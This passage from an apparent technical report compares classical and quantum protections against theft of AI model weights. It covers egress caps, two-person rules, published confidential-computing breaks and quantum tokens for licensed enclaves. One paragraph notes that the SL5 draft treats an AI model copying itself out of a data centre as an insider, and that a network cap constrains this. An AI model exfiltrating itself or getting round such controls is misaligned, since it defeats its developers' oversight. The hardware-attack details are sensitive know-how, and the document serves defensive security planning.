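A cap on outgoing data works well only if the site's legitimate output is much smaller than the model. One gigabyte holds roughly 250 million tokens of text, which could be plenty for a company's internal research. A public service with 100 million users who each read 1,000 tokens a day sends out about 400 gigabytes daily, and a thief who could use that whole allowance would copy a one-terabyte model in two and a half days. Splitting the service across 100 sites would cut each site's allowance to 4 gigabytes a day, but a thief inside several sites could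 take a different part of the model from each.

Caps don't protect keys. At an average of one gigabyte a day, the 32 bytes of k take about three milliseconds to send.

### Published breaks of confidential computing

The main confidential-computing technologies for server processors are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. They matter for GPUs too, because NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the server's processor for memory isolation and code checks, as Thiergart and colleagues point out. The table lists six attacks that researchers disclosed between September 2025 and November 2026, where "host" means the machine's operating system and hypervisor.

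| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What it exposed | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical | $50 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with older DDR4 memory | Security advisories |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical, plus control of the host | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys inside protected AMD machines | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
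| StackWarp, January 2026 | Control of the host | None | Attackers could run code inside protected AMD machines | Low severity; server patches since July 2025 |
| DDRop, September 2026 | One brief physical visit, plus control of the host | $159 in parts | Protected memory and forged attestation on Intel TDX; AMD also affected | Coordinated disclosure |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | Control of the host | None | Data inside protected AMD machines | Processor update dated August; server firmware planned for November |
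| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the host and its start-up firmware | None | Protected AMD memory, which attackers could also change; forged attestation | Firmware dated August; further update planned for December |

The software attacks matter most to a developer who runs its own data centre, because an outsider who takes over the host can carry them out without equipment or physical access. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* lists AMD's updates for Skyfall and Mior, which server makers have to pass on to customers. Mior came from ETH Zurich, where researchers had disclosed a similar attack, Fabricked, in April. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked gave a malicious host full access to protected AMD memory, with a 100% success rate.

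Physical attacks are harder to fix. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption of current processors with an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. AMD also described the techniques in *TDXRay*, a software attack that traces a protected program's memory use, as known and out of scope in its security bulletin.

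These attacks take little money or time on site. KU Leuven (2025) says that a data centre maintenance worker could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, and The Hacker News (2025) gives the $50 price. The attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) required only one short visit to a machine and could then be run entirely through software. An optional, stronger setting of Intel's TDX prevents the attacker from reading other tenants' memory, but not from forging the attestation of a machine the attacker controls.

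Forged attestation is especially serious for weights because a key server that accepted it would send the thief the key that decrypts them. With TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no protection. Pogorelec notes that the Weight Custody Manifest cannot prevent such a theft, because a signature made with a stolen chip key looks the same as a genuine one.

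Key servers could also check a chip's location. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure places. Ordinary attestation does not establish location, and SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a related weakness found by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues. An attacker could divert an attested connection to a compromised machine, and none of the seven countermeasures they tested prevented it. Functionality localization would use physics to tie a program to a place, but its proof relies on ideal obfuscation.

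### The five routes compared

The table compares the most suitable classical measure for each route with the most suitable quantum scheme. The dates are rough judgements. In 2025 IBM announced plans for a machine with 200 logical qubits in 2029 and one with 2,000 in 2033. That would be enough qubits for some small quantum keys, but the plans are for computing, not for storage over months or years.

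| Route | Classical measure | What it trusts | Quantum scheme | What it trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider on the network | Isolated network with a cap; caps now, full SL5 by 2028–29 at best | The limiter, and the absence of another way out | Leakage-resilient storage of k; 2030s at the earliest | No quantum link out, and a safe decryption key |
| Insider with storage access | Shared keys and two-person rules; now | Custodians who do not collude | Regular theft test; 2030s at the earliest | A decryption key kept elsewhere, and no contact between thief and server |
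| Physical access | Guarded rooms, enclosures and confidential computing; partly now | Guards and chips | Copy-protected model; no foreseeable date | Obfuscation |
| Licensee | Keys released to attested chips; early versions now | The chip and its maker | Weights sent as light; perhaps a few years for small models | Low-loss fibre and limits on the client's attacks |
| Distillation | Query limits and account monitoring; now | Checks on who the customers are | One-time tokens; no foreseeable date without a trusted box | Obfuscation or a trusted box |

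Against an outsider, a cap and a quantum key would complement each other. The cap slows the theft of a terabyte of weights but not of a 32-byte key. Leakage-resilient storage prevents the stored k from leaving as ordinary bits, but doesn't protect weights that a server has already decrypted. In practice, a hardware security module also keeps its master key off the network, without any qubits, so the quantum version helps only if an intruder can defeat the module. The SL5 draft treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the data centre as a kind of insider, but the cap covers this threat too, because the model would have to use the network, as a remote thief would.

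Isolation could also make it impractical to train one model across several data centres, because under the SL5 draft the developer has to move anything too large for the cap between sites on encrypted disks. The developer could send the disks' keys under unclonable encryption, but waiting to send the keys until the disks have arrived works nearly as well.

Two-person rules are the cheapest way to stop an insider, and they also cover employees cleared to decrypt, whom the theft test does not. Unlike classical storage, the quantum test reveals theft of the protected key without relying on the server's logs, which an insider who copies a file may also be able to alter. The test would require 768 logical qubits that survive for years. The developer might do more good by spending the same money on vetting. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough for SL5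 without government help.

For both approaches, the hardest thief to stop is one with physical access to a running machine. Copy protection is the only scheme here that would leave no readable weights in the machine, but it would take decades to produce each token on the kind of quantum computer that engineers have planned in detail. Until that changes, the defence is physical security. The SL5 draft calls for interlocking doors, shielded racks and alarms that guards answer within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the material is stored. It also calls for chip features that take years to develop, so AI developers have to involve chip makers early. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a US national effort to speed up this work.

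Chip-based protection is weakest on this route because a licensee can take as long as it likes to attack hardware in its own building, and a $159 device is a small expense for a competitor. Sending weights as light avoids the problem because the licensee never receives a weight file, but it would suit only small models on short fibres. A developer of a large language model who does not trust a licensee should host the model itself.

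Hosting also lets the developer control distillation by counting queries and closing accounts. No quantum scheme makes the model's replies less useful for training another model. One-time tokens could help only where the developer cannot monitor queries, which in practice means when a licensee runs the model offline.

### Guarantees from physics and the boxes they need

The record of broken chips is the best argument for quantum schemes. A secret on a chip is safe only as long as attackers lack the tools to extract it, and those tools keep getting cheaper. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment that they replaced for under $1,000. A no-cloning bound holds against any present or future tools. If a thief splits a properly made unclonable ciphertext between two people, the chance that both can decrypt it is negligible.

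Quantum tokens also limit the damage from a single break, because an issuer can prepare each one with its own independent secret. An attacker who breaks one token learns nothing about the others. By contrast, an attestation key taken from one Intel chip let researchers vouch for software on any machine until somebody revoked the key.

But these guarantees protect the quantum state, not the weights a thief wants. The schemes that avoid obfuscation mostly protect a key until somebody uses it. To protect a model while it runs, a vendor needs either obfuscation or a trusted enclave. The weights are readable inside an enclave, so a thief who breaks into it can copy them without copying the quantum state. If obfuscation good enough to hide a neural network existed, it would already provide most of the enclave's protection, and the quantum state would add only a limit on copies or runs.

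Quantum equipment has physical weaknesses as well. In 2010 Lars Lydersen and colleagues showed that an eavesdropper could learn the entire secret key in two commercial quantum key distribution systems without being noticed. The theory was sound, but the systems' detectors did not behave as it assumed. The issuer's secret descriptions of its quantum states are also ordinary bits, which it would probably keep in a hardware security module.

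The second argument is stronger for the next several years. A developer worried about attacks on chips gains more from controlling physical access to the chips than from adding qubits, because only access control protects the weights in memory. The argument from physics will become stronger if long-lived quantum memory becomes cheap, but mainly for keys in storage and transit.

### An enclave that runs on quantum tokens

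The two kinds of security can also work together. Suppose a developer licenses a model for 10,000 prompts to a customer on an isolated network. The weights run inside a hardware enclave, a machine with confidential computing. A simple enclave would count the prompts and stop at 10,000.

The customer could attack the counter by restoring the enclave to an earlier state. If the enclave has answered 9,000 prompts and the customer restores data from yesterday, when the count was 8,000, the customer gets 1,000 extra prompts and can repeat this indefinitely. The threat is realistic because De Meulemeester and colleagues found that the Intel and AMD technologies they attacked do not guarantee that protected memory is up to date.

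With quantum tokens, the developer would instead deliver 10,000 signature tokens and store their secret descriptions in the enclave. Each prompt would then work as follows:

1. The enclave reduces the prompt to a 256-bit fingerprint.
2. The customer signs the fingerprint by measuring one token, choosing the standard or Hadamard basis for each bit, and gives the enclave the resulting strings.
3. The enclave checks the strings against its secret descriptions.
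4. If they are valid, it runs the model, using a hash of the prompt and the signature in place of random numbers, and releases the reply.

Restoring the enclave no longer helps the customer, because resubmitting the old signature gives only the old reply and the used token cannot sign a new prompt. The enclave accepts only ordinary bits, which rules out the rewinding attack. The design needs no obfuscation because the enclave hides the checker and the weights.

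Tokens also handle crashes better. A counter has to record a run before releasing the reply, or a customer could interrupt it to keep the run from being counted. An honest customer whose machine crashes between those two steps therefore loses a prompt. With a token, the customer can submit the same signature again.

However, a developer can get the same protection without qubits if the enclave has an occasional connection to the outside. The customer sends each fingerprint to the developer, who counts it and returns an ordinary digital signature. That signature is also valid for only one prompt, so restoring the enclave is again useless. Blind signing would hide the fingerprint from the developer. The quantum token's advantage over this arrangement is that it works offline. A counter in a second tamper-resistant chip also works offline, but the quantum token doesn't depend on such a chip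 to keep the count.

Offline use would require about 655 million logical qubits for 10,000 prompts, at one 65,536-qubit token per prompt. Customers who know their prompts in advance, such as those processing a stack of documents, could sign a fingerprint of 1,000 prompts at once and need only ten tokens, or about 655,000 qubits. The newer, smaller tokens don't fit this design easily, because signing with them can require running a checker in superposition. The enclave accepts only ordinary bits, so the developer would have to publish an obfuscated checker.

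The developer could use tokens to limit machines instead of prompts. Each time an enclave starts, the customer would have to sign its newly generated public key with a token before the enclave would unlock the weights. Fifty machines that restart once a month would use 600 tokens a year. The scheme would stop a customer from starting a hundred machines on a licence for fifty, but a machine that had started could answer any number of prompts.

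Neither version protects the weights from someone who can read the enclave's memory. A forged attestation would be just as damaging, because the developer would then send the weights to a machine with no enclave. Every attack in the table of breaks exposed protected data, let attackers run code inside a protected machine, or let them forge attestation. The tokens would therefore help only against a customer who can restore an enclave's old data but cannot do any of those things.
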